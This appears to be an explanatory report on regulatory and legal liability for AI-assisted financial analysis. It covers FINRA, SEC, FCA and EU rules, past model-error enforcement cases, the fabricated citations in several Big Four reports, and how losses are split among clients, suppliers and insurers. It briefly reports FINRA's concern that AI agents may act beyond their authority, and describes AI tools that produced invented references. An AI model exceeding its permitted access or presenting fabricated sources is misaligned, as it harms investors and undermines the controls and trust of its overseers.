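FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool. Rule 3110, which is binding, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision tailored to its business. The firm has to supervise staff who use AI to write for clients. It may also use AI for some of the supervision, such as scanning employees' emails for improper promises. If it does, FINRA suggests that the firm's policies consider whether the model is reliable and accurate.

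The rules on communications require fair and balanced content, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A qualified supervisor usually has to approve a retail communication, such as a market summary for 30 clients, before the firm sends it. The firm can generally review correspondence afterwards. A chatbot that answers clients live leaves no time to approve each answer, so the firm depends on testing it beforehand and reviewing a sample of its answers later.

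FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise. An agent may act beyond its authority, lack specialist knowledge, or pursue a badly designed goal in a way that harms investors. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to involve a person and how to restrict what an agent can do. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later FINRA post about agents, says that it creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones.

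FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora, a quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The report's suggestions about agents are also more concrete, and include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. These are still suggested practices, not rules. A firm can apply all of them to an agent that drafts research without limiting its work. An agent that rebalances clients' portfolios needs access to trading, so a firm that deploys one should be ready to explain its other safeguards.

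Individual supervisors at broker-dealers have much the same legal defence as supervisors at audit firms if they followed sound procedures and had no warning signs.

### What an investment adviser owes the client

A broker-dealer must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, so it must put the client's interests first throughout the relationship. This fiduciary duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 1963. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

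**Care** requires the adviser to understand the client's goals and to investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Suppose an adviser recommends the packaging company's shares after reading an AI summary that omits the customer who buys 40% of its output. The adviser breaches the duty if a reasonable adviser would have looked further, not merely because the summary was incomplete. Most advisers would ask about a customer of that size.

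The **duty of loyalty** requires the adviser to disclose conflicts of interest fully and fairly. A tool that ranks funds could favour the adviser's own products if its scoring formula includes fee income. The adviser would have to disclose that conflict or remove it, even if every figure in the ranking were correct.

One part of the Act lets the SEC act against an adviser for negligence without proving intent to deceive. Advisers must also adopt written compliance procedures and review them every year. SEC examiners are likely to ask how these duties apply to AI. For fiscal year 2027, the SEC (2026) lists advisers' fiduciary obligations and "super intelligence" among its examination priorities.

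### AXA Rosenberg: the hidden coding error

Two SEC cases about conventional investment models show how the regulator might treat a faulty AI tool. Both settled, so they reflect how the SEC applies the law but don't bind courts.

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a computer model that chose shares. An error entered the model's code in April 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*. The SEC's order describes a mistake in units, much like those AI tools make. One part of the system supplied some figures as decimals and others as percentages, and another part combined them without converting them properly. A risk recorded as 0.05 instead of 5 looks a hundred times smaller, so the model gave some risks far too little weight. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* says the error disabled a key component for managing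 risk.

Senior managers learned of the error in June 2009. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had developed the model, told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. That October he denied that the model had any significant errors, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges Quant Manager With Fraud* (2011). The firm blamed its poor performance on other causes. InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* reports that he told SEC staff about the error in March 2010, after hearing that an examination was coming, and that clients found out a month later.

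An error in AXA Rosenberg's code affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. In February 2011 three AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by NYU, the breach was that the firm "concealed from investors a material error in its computer code". Rosenberg himself, who the SEC said chose to conceal the error, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry.

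The treatment of everyone else supports the view that conduct after the discovery mattered most. The investigation led to only two enforcement actions, one against the companies and one against Rosenberg, and none against the programmers. The SEC took no action against a senior executive partly because he cooperated, according to its *AXA Rosenberg*.

The error went unnoticed for 26 months and then stayed hidden from clients for another ten. The fraud charge was for concealing the error, but the firm repaid the whole loss. A firm that finds an error in its AI tool may avoid a fraud charge by disclosing it quickly, but it won't necessarily repay less. The settlement also required the group to hire an independent consultant and give compliance staff a larger role, according to NYU, so the SEC evidently wanted better controls as well as more honesty.

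### Two Sigma: the weakness that staff knew about

The SEC's case against Two Sigma, a New York fund manager, concerned its delay in fixing known weaknesses in some of its investment models and did not depend on concealment. The SEC found that by March 2019 employees had recognised that the weaknesses could hurt clients' returns. One weakness was that staff could change a model's settings without permission. Two Sigma did not deal with the weaknesses until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments it otherwise would not have made.

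In January 2025 two Two Sigma companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. They had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The SEC found four kinds of breach:

- They breached their fiduciary duty by failing to deal reasonably with known weaknesses.
- They had no adequate written procedures for those weaknesses.
- They failed to supervise the employee.
- They broke a rule protecting whistleblowers, through the wording of agreements with departing staff.

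The last breach was unrelated to the models, so the $90 million was not a penalty for their faults alone. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The employee faces much more serious charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years (Foley, *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away*, 2025). Prosecutors allege that when the firm discovered his changes, he made more to hide them. The company was liable for leaving such changes possible, whether or not a jury convicts him.

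### When a firm knows that its AI tool is faulty

Both cases suggest that a firm's position changes once someone finds a fault. In the sample audit record for the packaging company, the AI tool left leases out of the debt ratio in two runs out of three. An investment adviser that saw the same pattern in its own tool could stop using the tool for debt ratios, add a step that reads the loan agreement, and recheck past advice. If it instead noted the problem and carried on for four years, its conduct would look a lot like Two Sigma's.

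A firm that avoids testing its tools so as not to learn of their faults can still be liable, because negligence also covers faults that a careful firm would have found. In 2018, several Transamerica companies agreed to pay about $97 million over investment models that an inexperienced junior analyst had built. The SEC found that the companies had marketed products based on the models without confirming that the models worked as intended.

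No SEC or FINRA case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve research or advice that a generative AI tool got wrong. The SEC's "AI-washing" cases, such as those in which two advisers paid a total of $400,000 in March 2024, concerned marketing. The older cases involving models are therefore the best guide, but AXA Rosenberg's programmers could find and correct the faulty code, while an adviser usually can't correct a language model. The adviser may have to restrict the tool's use or add checks, and then show by testing that these measures work.

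### Senior managers in the UK

The UK's senior managers regime, which is binding, makes named individuals responsible before anything goes wrong. People in the most important roles need approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, or from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). A formal statement sets out what each of them is responsible for. If an AI tool gives clients bad advice, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that part of the business.

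To hold a named manager liable, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Conduct rules also require almost everyone who works in financial services, including junior staff, to act with due skill, care and diligence, so an adviser who forwards an AI recommendation without reading it could be in breach.

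It is less clear what "reasonable steps" means when software does most of the work. At the start of 2026, lawyers were urging the FCA to clarify this (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*). The FCA had just asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to review how AI would change retail financial services. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published that July, drew on 140 written submissions. No firm argued for changing how the regime holds managers accountable.

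The review describes five roles for a person working with AI and assesses how well the regime would work for each.

| Human role | What the AI does | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Serves as a tool | Effectively |
| **Collaborator** | Works alongside the person | Effectively |
| **Consultant** | Recommends; the person decides | Effectively, though the person may need to challenge the output |
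| **Approver** | Prepares actions; the person authorises them | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| **Observer** | Acts within limits; the person monitors | Meaningful human control is likely to be hard to prove |

The review may be too optimistic about the consultant role. Accountability is clear when a person makes the decision, but in the experiments on human review, people often failed to challenge a wrong answer, especially if the error was one of definition. Showing that a person made every final decision is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a senior manager took reasonable steps. Records of how many errors those people catch would be better evidence.

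Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and set stronger expectations for monitoring AI after a firm starts using it. The FCA said in an October speech, republished as Crowdfund Insider's *Building The Future Of Finance In The Age Of AI* (2026), that it was putting six of the seven main recommendations into practice immediately. FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA had ruled out new regulations for AI and promised instead to publish examples of good and poor practice. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected those examples later in 2026.

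Under the regime, nobody answers for advice that a consumer gets directly from a general-purpose chatbot whose developer isn't an authorised firm. About 26% of UK adults in the review's research trusted such tools for financial advice, and few realised that they might have no formal route to compensation. Mills therefore recommended examining within three to six months whether these tools should come under financial regulation. The chatbot itself can't be sued or prosecuted, because AI systems have no legal personality.

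### The EU's position

In a public statement in May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, said that firms using AI to serve retail investors must still comply with MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and act in their clients' best interests. The firm's management body remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA expects the members of that body to understand how the firm uses AI. The statement is guidance, but the duties under MiFID II are binding.

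ESMA's statement also covers staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge, which leaves directors responsible for tools they never approved. Directors can provide approved tools, block others on work computers, and check whether staff follow the policy.

The EU's AI Act also imposes prescriptive duties on "high-risk" systems, as BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* explains. In lending, the high-risk category covers tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. It doesn't include equity research or credit memos about companies, so the memo on the packaging company would fall outside the Act's strictest requirements even though it might support a much larger loan.

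### Banks and the tools they buy

A bank that buys its credit memo tool still answers for the loans it makes. Under 2023 guidance from US federal regulators, using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and legally. The regulators expect the board to oversee how management handles the risk. The guidance isn't binding, but banks are legally required to operate safely and soundly. The OCC's framework for examiners also covers AI suppliers.

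The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with financial regulation even when a supplier provides the technology.

In the UK, the existing rules on outsourcing and the senior managers regime already apply to AI, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. Regulators can hold individuals responsible under these rules, as an earlier case shows. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by another company in its parent's group, and many lost access to their accounts. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. Among other failings, the bank had not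 obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform.

An AI supplier's promise that its new model is "more accurate" is the same kind of assurance. A manager responsible for the credit memo tool would be better off with a contract that requires notice of model changes, a retest after each change, and a plan for writing memos without the tool. Small banks may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract, but they can still refuse to use the new version for loan decisions until they have tested it.

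The board needs to know which decisions depend on the tool, who is in charge of it, what the tests found and who can switch it off, but it doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics. In its response to the FCA's review, CFA Institute (2026) warned of firms that report formal accountability for AI but have little practical understanding of complex or bought-in models. Having formally named someone as responsible would not help such a firm when something went wrong.

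### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is named | What they must show | What defence exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFA Institute standards** | Each member or candidate, including supervisors | A reasonable and adequate basis for the recommendation | Diligent research, even if the investment does badly |
| **US analyst certification** | The analyst | That the report reflects their own views | Honest belief |
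| **US broker-dealers** | The firm and its supervisors | A reasonably designed system of supervision | Sound procedures, followed properly, with no warning signs |
| **US investment advisers** | The firm, and sometimes individuals | Care, loyalty and disclosure of conflicts | Reasonable care; good intentions are not enough |
| **UK senior managers** | An approved person for each key area | Reasonable steps, though the regulator must prove they were missing | The steps were reasonable in the circumstances |
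| **EU investment firms** | The firm and its management body | Compliance with MiFID II, whether or not the firm uses AI | Depends on the duty and on national law |
| **Bought-in tools at banks** | The board and, in the UK, a senior manager | Effective control of the supplier | Proper checks before and during the contract |

Most of these defences depend on what the person knew and did, so records from the time are essential. The analyst certification is the exception, because an analyst can honestly hold a view that rests on poor research.

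### A specific AI rule or general duties

Supporters of a specific rule argue that, under general duties, people learn what they did wrong only after the harm. Two Sigma's staff recognised the weaknesses in March 2019, and the SEC imposed its penalty nearly six years later. A rule requiring controls over changes to investment models might have protected clients sooner. Managers would also prefer a clear list of controls to a dispute years later about whether the ones they chose were "reasonable". Without a list, cautious firms may avoid useful tools, and careless firms may adopt too few controls.

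The case for general duties is that they don't depend on a definition of AI. The SEC needed only a 1940 law to act over AXA Rosenberg's code and Two Sigma's models. A definition can easily cover too little or too much. The US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excluded generative AI by name just as banks were adopting it. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology. Critics objected that its definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. AI also changes faster than regulators can write rules. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between the start of the review in late 2025 and its publication the following July.

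CFA Institute opposes a separate AI rulebook, but it wants regulators to explain what "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" mean, and it asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026. That leaves the two sides disagreeing mostly about whether such explanations should be binding. Under the FCA's handbook, a firm that follows formal guidance in the circumstances it covers can generally expect the FCA to treat the firm as complying with the relevant rule. A list of good and poor practice may not offer the same protection, so managers could have more material to read without being much more certain that they comply.

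A rule can also be specific about what a system does without mentioning the technology behind it. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring broker-dealers with direct access to stock markets to have controls that block erroneous orders. Two years later, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls and didn't need to show that anyone had hidden the fault. A similar rule for any software that can trade, move money or send advice to clients would cover AI agents without having to define them. It would do less for written research, where the harm comes from readers believing an error and there is no order to block.

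## Correcting an error after release and deciding who pays

By the time somebody notices an error in an AI-assisted analysis, other people may have lent or invested money based on that analysis. The firm has to prevent further harm, and it may later have to argue with its client, supplier and insurer about who pays.

### From discovery to correction

Suppose a bank discovers that the latest version of its credit memo tool omits leases when it calculates debt. The bank should first stop using the tool for that task, or for every task if nobody yet knows how far the fault extends. It should also turn off any automatic deletion and keep the faulty version, the prompts and the logs, because it will need them to trace the cause and may have to produce them in court.

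The bank then searches its records for every memo that the faulty version produced. Suppose it finds 600, of which 210 concern borrowers with leases. At five minutes each, staff can recalculate those 210 ratios in about 18 hours. If nine borrowers exceed their limits, correcting only the memo that somebody complained about would have missed the other eight.

Next, the bank judges which errors are material. An error in a credit memo is material if the right figure could have changed the decision or the terms of the loan, so the size of the error is a poor guide. With a limit of 3.25, correcting a figure from 3.2 to 3.3 reveals a breach, while a larger correction from 1.0 to 1.4 changes neither the decision nor the terms.

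People relying on a material error need to know before the investigation ends. A first notice can state which figure is unreliable and when a corrected memo will follow. It may have to go well beyond the original recipients, because taking the original off a website doesn't correct copies elsewhere. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, found that a newspaper article citing a faulty EY report had run in more than 60 Australian papers and that three chatbots were repeating the report's claims.

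The firm can correct a document if the error affects only part of it and the conclusion still holds. The new version should carry a date and list the changes. If the firm can't tell which statements are sound, it should withdraw the whole document until it has checked them.

The last step is to trace the cause, which may not be the model. If the reviewer had the loan agreement and still missed the leases, a better model would not fix the weakness in the review. The bank should add the failed memos to its test cases before it uses the tool again.

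### Errors in published accounts

Companies and auditors have binding duties when the error is in published accounts. The international accounting standard IAS 8 requires a company to correct a material error from an earlier period by restating the old figures in the next accounts it issues. UK directors may also revise defective accounts under the Companies Act, and a court can order them to. A listed company may have to tell the market sooner if the error would affect its share price.

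In the US, a company has four business days to file a public notice after it concludes that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts. Accountants call the full correction and reissue of old accounts a "Big R" restatement. A "little r" restatement corrects errors that were immaterial in each past year but would distort the current year if the company corrected them all at once. An AI tool that repeats the same error every year could easily cause one. If a tool overstates assets by another $0.5 million each year for five years, and the materiality threshold is $2 million, no single year's error is material, but the accumulated $2.5 million is. Both kinds of restatement can trigger the recovery of executives' bonuses.

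Under non-binding guidance from SEC staff, even a small misstatement may be material if, for example, it hides a breach of a loan agreement.

Under ISA (UK) 560, auditors don't have to keep looking for errors after a company issues its accounts. But if they discover a fact that might have changed the audit report, they must discuss it with management, decide whether the accounts need amending and ask what management intends to do. If management amends the accounts, the auditor checks the changes, reviews how the company is informing people who have the old version, and issues a new report. If management does nothing, the auditor must try to prevent further reliance on the old report.

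The PCAOB's AS 2905 imposes similar duties in the US. If the company refuses to make the necessary disclosure, the auditor may have to notify regulators and the people known to be relying on the report. The rule concerns facts that already existed at the date of the report. It would cover the equipment maker's refund clauses, which were in the contracts all along, but normally not a customer's unexpected bankruptcy months later.

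Sometimes an audit firm learns that its tool was faulty without knowing of any misstatement. Another PCAOB standard, AS 2901, covers audits that turn out to lack a necessary procedure. The auditor has to consider whether the remaining evidence supports the opinion and, if it doesn't, perform the missing procedure or an alternative. If the tool missed refund clauses, the auditor might have to recheck the contracts in every affected audit.

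### Deloitte's two government reports

The best-known errors at the Big Four were in advisory and marketing reports, not audits. In two of the five cases, governments had paid Deloitte for the work.

The Australian case is the best documented, because two government departments released the correspondence. In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties, under a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The final report, dated July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found the errors.

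Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. Just before issuing the report, staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the tool a complete source list, but it still produced false references. Reviewers caught only some of the errors. Here the task let the tool change the evidence for the report's claims, though many firms would put formatting in their lowest risk tier.

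On 8 September the client demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment, A$97,587.11. In its letter, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the client argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte had told the finance department that the client knew the cause of the errors, but the client said in the letter that nobody had told it AI was responsible.

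Deloitte repaid about 22% of the contract's original value. It also sent a corrected report and said that its findings were unaffected. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first enquiry had named four false references, and Deloitte's own review found more. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records a further corrected version in February 2026. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review, although Deloitte called it independent. A client with a lot at stake would do better to have an outsider decide whether the findings are still valid.

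In Canada, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte C$1.6 million for a report on staffing its health service. In November 2025 a local news outlet, The Independent, revealed that the report cited research papers that did not exist. According to Fortune (2025), the report used some of them to support its cost-effectiveness analysis. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes the firm as saying it had used AI for "a small number of research citations", would correct them and stood by its recommendations. Deloitte did not say whether it would refund any of the fee.

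A resident complained to the province's accounting body, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* explains that the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and that the registered accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, was not involved. A client that expects an accounting firm's professional standards to apply should check which company will sign the contract.

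### Marketing reports from EY, KPMG and PwC

GPTZero found the errors in the other three cases. It has a commercial interest in the results, but anyone can check whether a cited article exists. Its findings on references are therefore easier to trust than its estimates of how much text an AI wrote. The cases can't show how common such errors are. Sherwood News' *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports* says GPTZero had scanned more than 3,000 consulting documents and regarded EY's as one of the worst.

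EY Canada's report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes helped its consultants promote cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. Published counts of the report's false references differ. GPTZero gave no total in its own report, but said that almost all the web addresses in the source list were broken or fake and that more than half the titles matched no real source. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes a press release giving the count as 16 of 27 (59%). Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* reported more than 70%, perhaps through confusion with the press release's separate claim that AI had generated 72% of the report.

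One false reference, to a McKinsey study, had appeared in a financial technology blog six months earlier. A reviewer who searched for the title might have found the blog and wrongly concluded that the study existed. EY removed the report in May 2026 and said that it was reviewing what had happened and that the report was unconnected to any client's work.

KPMG's report described how companies around the world were using AI agents. In June 2026 GPTZero reported that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to judge.

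Of the 33 citations that GPTZero could match to a likely source, it rated 12 as supporting the report's claim, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. The citation for UBS, the Swiss bank, led to a real article that did not describe AI agents. A citation to a Salesforce survey had the wrong title, but the survey did support the claim. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others disputed its claims about them.

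PwC Middle East's reports had fewer invented references but made serious errors in their claims. Across four reports, GPTZero found only four citations that met its strict definition of a fake. But one report said that four governments were using a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, and none of the cited sources mentioned it. PwC Australia had run surveys with a similar name, which may explain part of the confusion. Another report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the cited source gave 3.58 million.

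International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* says that the Financial Times verified the findings and that the papers were meant to help partners win consulting work. In July 2026 PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. PwC would also need to find evidence for the claims about governments and charging points or delete them, because new citations alone would not be enough.

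### What a client can recover

A client normally claims under its contract. In the UK, a business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, so a wrong figure is not automatically a breach. The client has to show that a competent firm would have avoided or caught the error, and that the error caused a loss. A firm can also promise more than reasonable care in its contract. Under the Australian department's contract, the final payment depended on the quality of the report, so the department could demand that payment back without proving that the false references had caused it a loss.

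English courts have not yet decided how these principles apply to AI-assisted financial work. The nearest thing to an authority is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but courts will probably consider it.

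The taskforce's main conclusion is that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without being at fault itself, but this rule doesn't extend to an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person. A client therefore has to find fault in what people did, such as how they chose the tool or reviewed its output. The firm can still be liable for an employee who used the tool negligently. The taskforce also warns that professionals could be liable for *not* using AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

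A client's own carelessness can reduce what it recovers. Grant Thornton wrongly advised a building society that it could use an accounting method that hid swings in the value of its interest rate swaps. When the error came to light, the society had to close the swaps at a heavy loss. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court held the firm liable for that loss because its advice had been about exactly this risk, but halved the damages because the society had also managed the swaps badly. A client that ignored an obvious contradiction in an AI-assisted report could face a similar reduction.

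Most firms also cap their liability in the engagement letter, often at a fixed sum or a multiple of the fee. Deloitte Australia's letters carry a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability. Caps are harder to apply to UK statutory audits, because the Companies Act allows an auditor to cap its liability to the company only if shareholders approve the agreement, and a court can raise the cap if it is not fair and reasonable.

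### Readers who never hired the firm

An investor or lender without a contract must rely mainly on negligence law, which rarely covers pure economic loss. The main exception in English law comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank about a customer's finances, received a favourable answer and lost money when the customer failed. The House of Lords held that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

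*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited this duty for auditors. Caparo bought shares in a company after reading its audited accounts, took the company over, and claimed that the accounts had overstated its profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the audit was meant to help shareholders as a group supervise the company. To succeed, an outsider generally has to show that the auditor knew a particular person would rely on the work for a particular purpose.

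US courts had reached a similar position much earlier. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants supplied 32 copies of an audited balance sheet for a company that was in fact insolvent, and a lender relied on one of them. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim but let a fraud claim go to trial. Judge Cardozo feared that negligence liability would be "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". For negligence claims, New York still requires a relationship close to a contract, while many other states also protect a limited group whom the accountant knew would receive the work.

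The argument for these limits is stronger for AI, because a single fault in a popular tool could affect thousands of reports at once. The argument against them is that investors often lose the most from a bad audit and can't negotiate a contract with the auditor. UK investors can sue a listed company over misleading published information, but they generally have to prove that a senior manager knew it was wrong or was reckless. That wouldn't cover a manager who honestly missed an AI tool's error.

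How the firm delivers the analysis can matter more than whether AI produced it. An adviser's chatbot that answers a named person's question about a particular investment is much closer to *Hedley Byrne* than a published market report, which has unknown readers and no single purpose. A disclaimer may help the adviser, but UK law limits unfair disclaimers, especially against consumers. A lender that wants to rely on a report written for somebody else should ask the firm for a reliance letter, in which the firm agrees to owe the lender a duty.

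### What the firm can recover from its supplier

A firm that has paid its client may try to recover the money from the AI tool's supplier. The contract between them will often decide who bears the risk, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says. Suppliers' standard terms commonly warn that output may be wrong, exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. The customer's loss can be hundreds of times the subscription fee, so a supplier without a cap would have to charge far more or refuse high-risk uses.

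The firm also has to prove a breach. If the supplier never promised in the contract that the tool would include leases in debt, leaving them out may not be a breach. A promise to give notice of model changes is easier to enforce, because the firm can show when the supplier changed the model and when it gave notice. UK law lets courts strike out unreasonable limits on liability in a supplier's standard terms, but courts tend to hold businesses to what they signed, and the protection does not cover some international contracts.

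Suing the developer of the underlying model is even harder. The firm often has no contract with the developer, which may not know that anyone is using its model to calculate debt ratios. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

### Why product liability law doesn't help

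Product liability seems to avoid these problems, because a claimant has to prove a defect but not negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

However, the directive compensates individuals only for these harms: death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. A bank that makes a bad loan because of an AI memo has suffered none of these harms, and a company can't claim in any case. An individual who loses savings through faulty AI advice can't claim either, because the directive's recitals say that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. Compensating every financial loss without requiring fault would again raise the risk of unlimited claims that Cardozo feared.

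These claimants may still have rights under each country's own law. The EU dropped a proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for them to obtain evidence and prove causation. The UK's strict product liability is narrower than the EU's. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that UK strict liability covers AI inside a physical product but not standalone software, though the Law Commission is reviewing the law.

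### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Professional indemnity insurance, which US insurers call errors and omissions cover, pays claims over a firm's professional mistakes. Older policies usually didn't mention AI, so an AI-assisted mistake could be covered like any other. The UK head of professional indemnity at the insurer RSA said in Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure* that insurers were carrying this risk without having priced it.

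Some insurers are now cutting back cover for AI losses. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports policy renewals that exclude claims arising from "generative outputs" or "algorithmic processes". Read literally, the second phrase could include a spreadsheet. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) also describes sub-limits, which cap the cover for AI losses below the policy's main limit.

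Insurers have not adopted AI exclusions uniformly. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan say that the US insurer Berkley has applied an "absolute" AI exclusion to its errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. But Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* cautions that an insurer with regulatory approval for an exclusion won't necessarily use it. Fenwick describes a widely reported standard exclusion from January 2026 that applies to US general liability policies, not to professional indemnity. A firm therefore has to read its own policy, including any extra layers of cover above the main one.

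Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If a firm makes an error in 2026 under a policy that covers AI, renews with an AI exclusion in 2027 and receives the claim in 2028, it may have no cover. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that such claims often arrive long after the event. Many policies let a firm report a problem as soon as it learns of one, so that any later claim falls under the policy in force at the time of the report.

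Policies also commonly forbid the firm to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The firm can still notify the insurer the same day and tell the client that the figure is wrong, so that the client stops relying on it, and leave the question of compensation for later.

### Dividing a £2 million loss

In this invented example, a buyer hires an accounting firm to report on a business it wants to purchase. The firm's AI tool treats a one-off gain of £250,000 from selling a building as ordinary profit, and the firm's reviewer misses it. The buyer pays eight times annual profit, so it overpays by £2 million. The terms are:

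- The engagement letter caps the firm's liability at £1.5 million.
- The supplier promised that the tool would separate one-off items from ordinary profit. Its liability is capped at the last 12 months' fees, which were £60,000.
- The firm's insurance has a limit of £5 million and an excess of £100,000, the part of any claim that the firm pays itself.

The buyer's own finance team had a document showing the sale and never compared it with the report. Suppose a court puts 20% of the blame on the buyer. If *L* is the loss, *f* the buyer's share of the blame and *K* the cap, the firm owes

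min(*L*(1 − *f*), *K*) = min(£1.6 million, £1.5 million) = £1.5 million

The buyer bears the remaining £500,000, made up of £400,000 for its own fault and £100,000 above the cap. The firm then recovers £60,000 from the supplier. Under the usual English rule, that money goes first to any loss above the insurance limit, then to the insurer, and finally towards the firm's excess. The table compares three versions of the policy and leaves out legal costs.

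| Who bears the loss | AI fully covered | £500,000 sub-limit for AI, above the excess | AI excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client** | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| **Firm** | £100,000 | £940,000 | £1,440,000 |
| **Supplier** | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| **Insurer** | £1,340,000 | £500,000 | £0 |
| **Total** | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |

The client's share stays the same only if the firm can pay. A small firm without insurance might become insolvent and leave the client with much less than £1.5 million, so a client has good reason to ask about AI exclusions in the firm's insurance before signing.

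The exclusion also gives the firm a reason to ask its supplier for a higher liability cap. Raising the cap from £60,000 to £500,000 would give the firm another £440,000 and reduce its own loss to £1 million. If the firm's insurance fully covered AI, the insurer would receive that £440,000 and the firm would save nothing.
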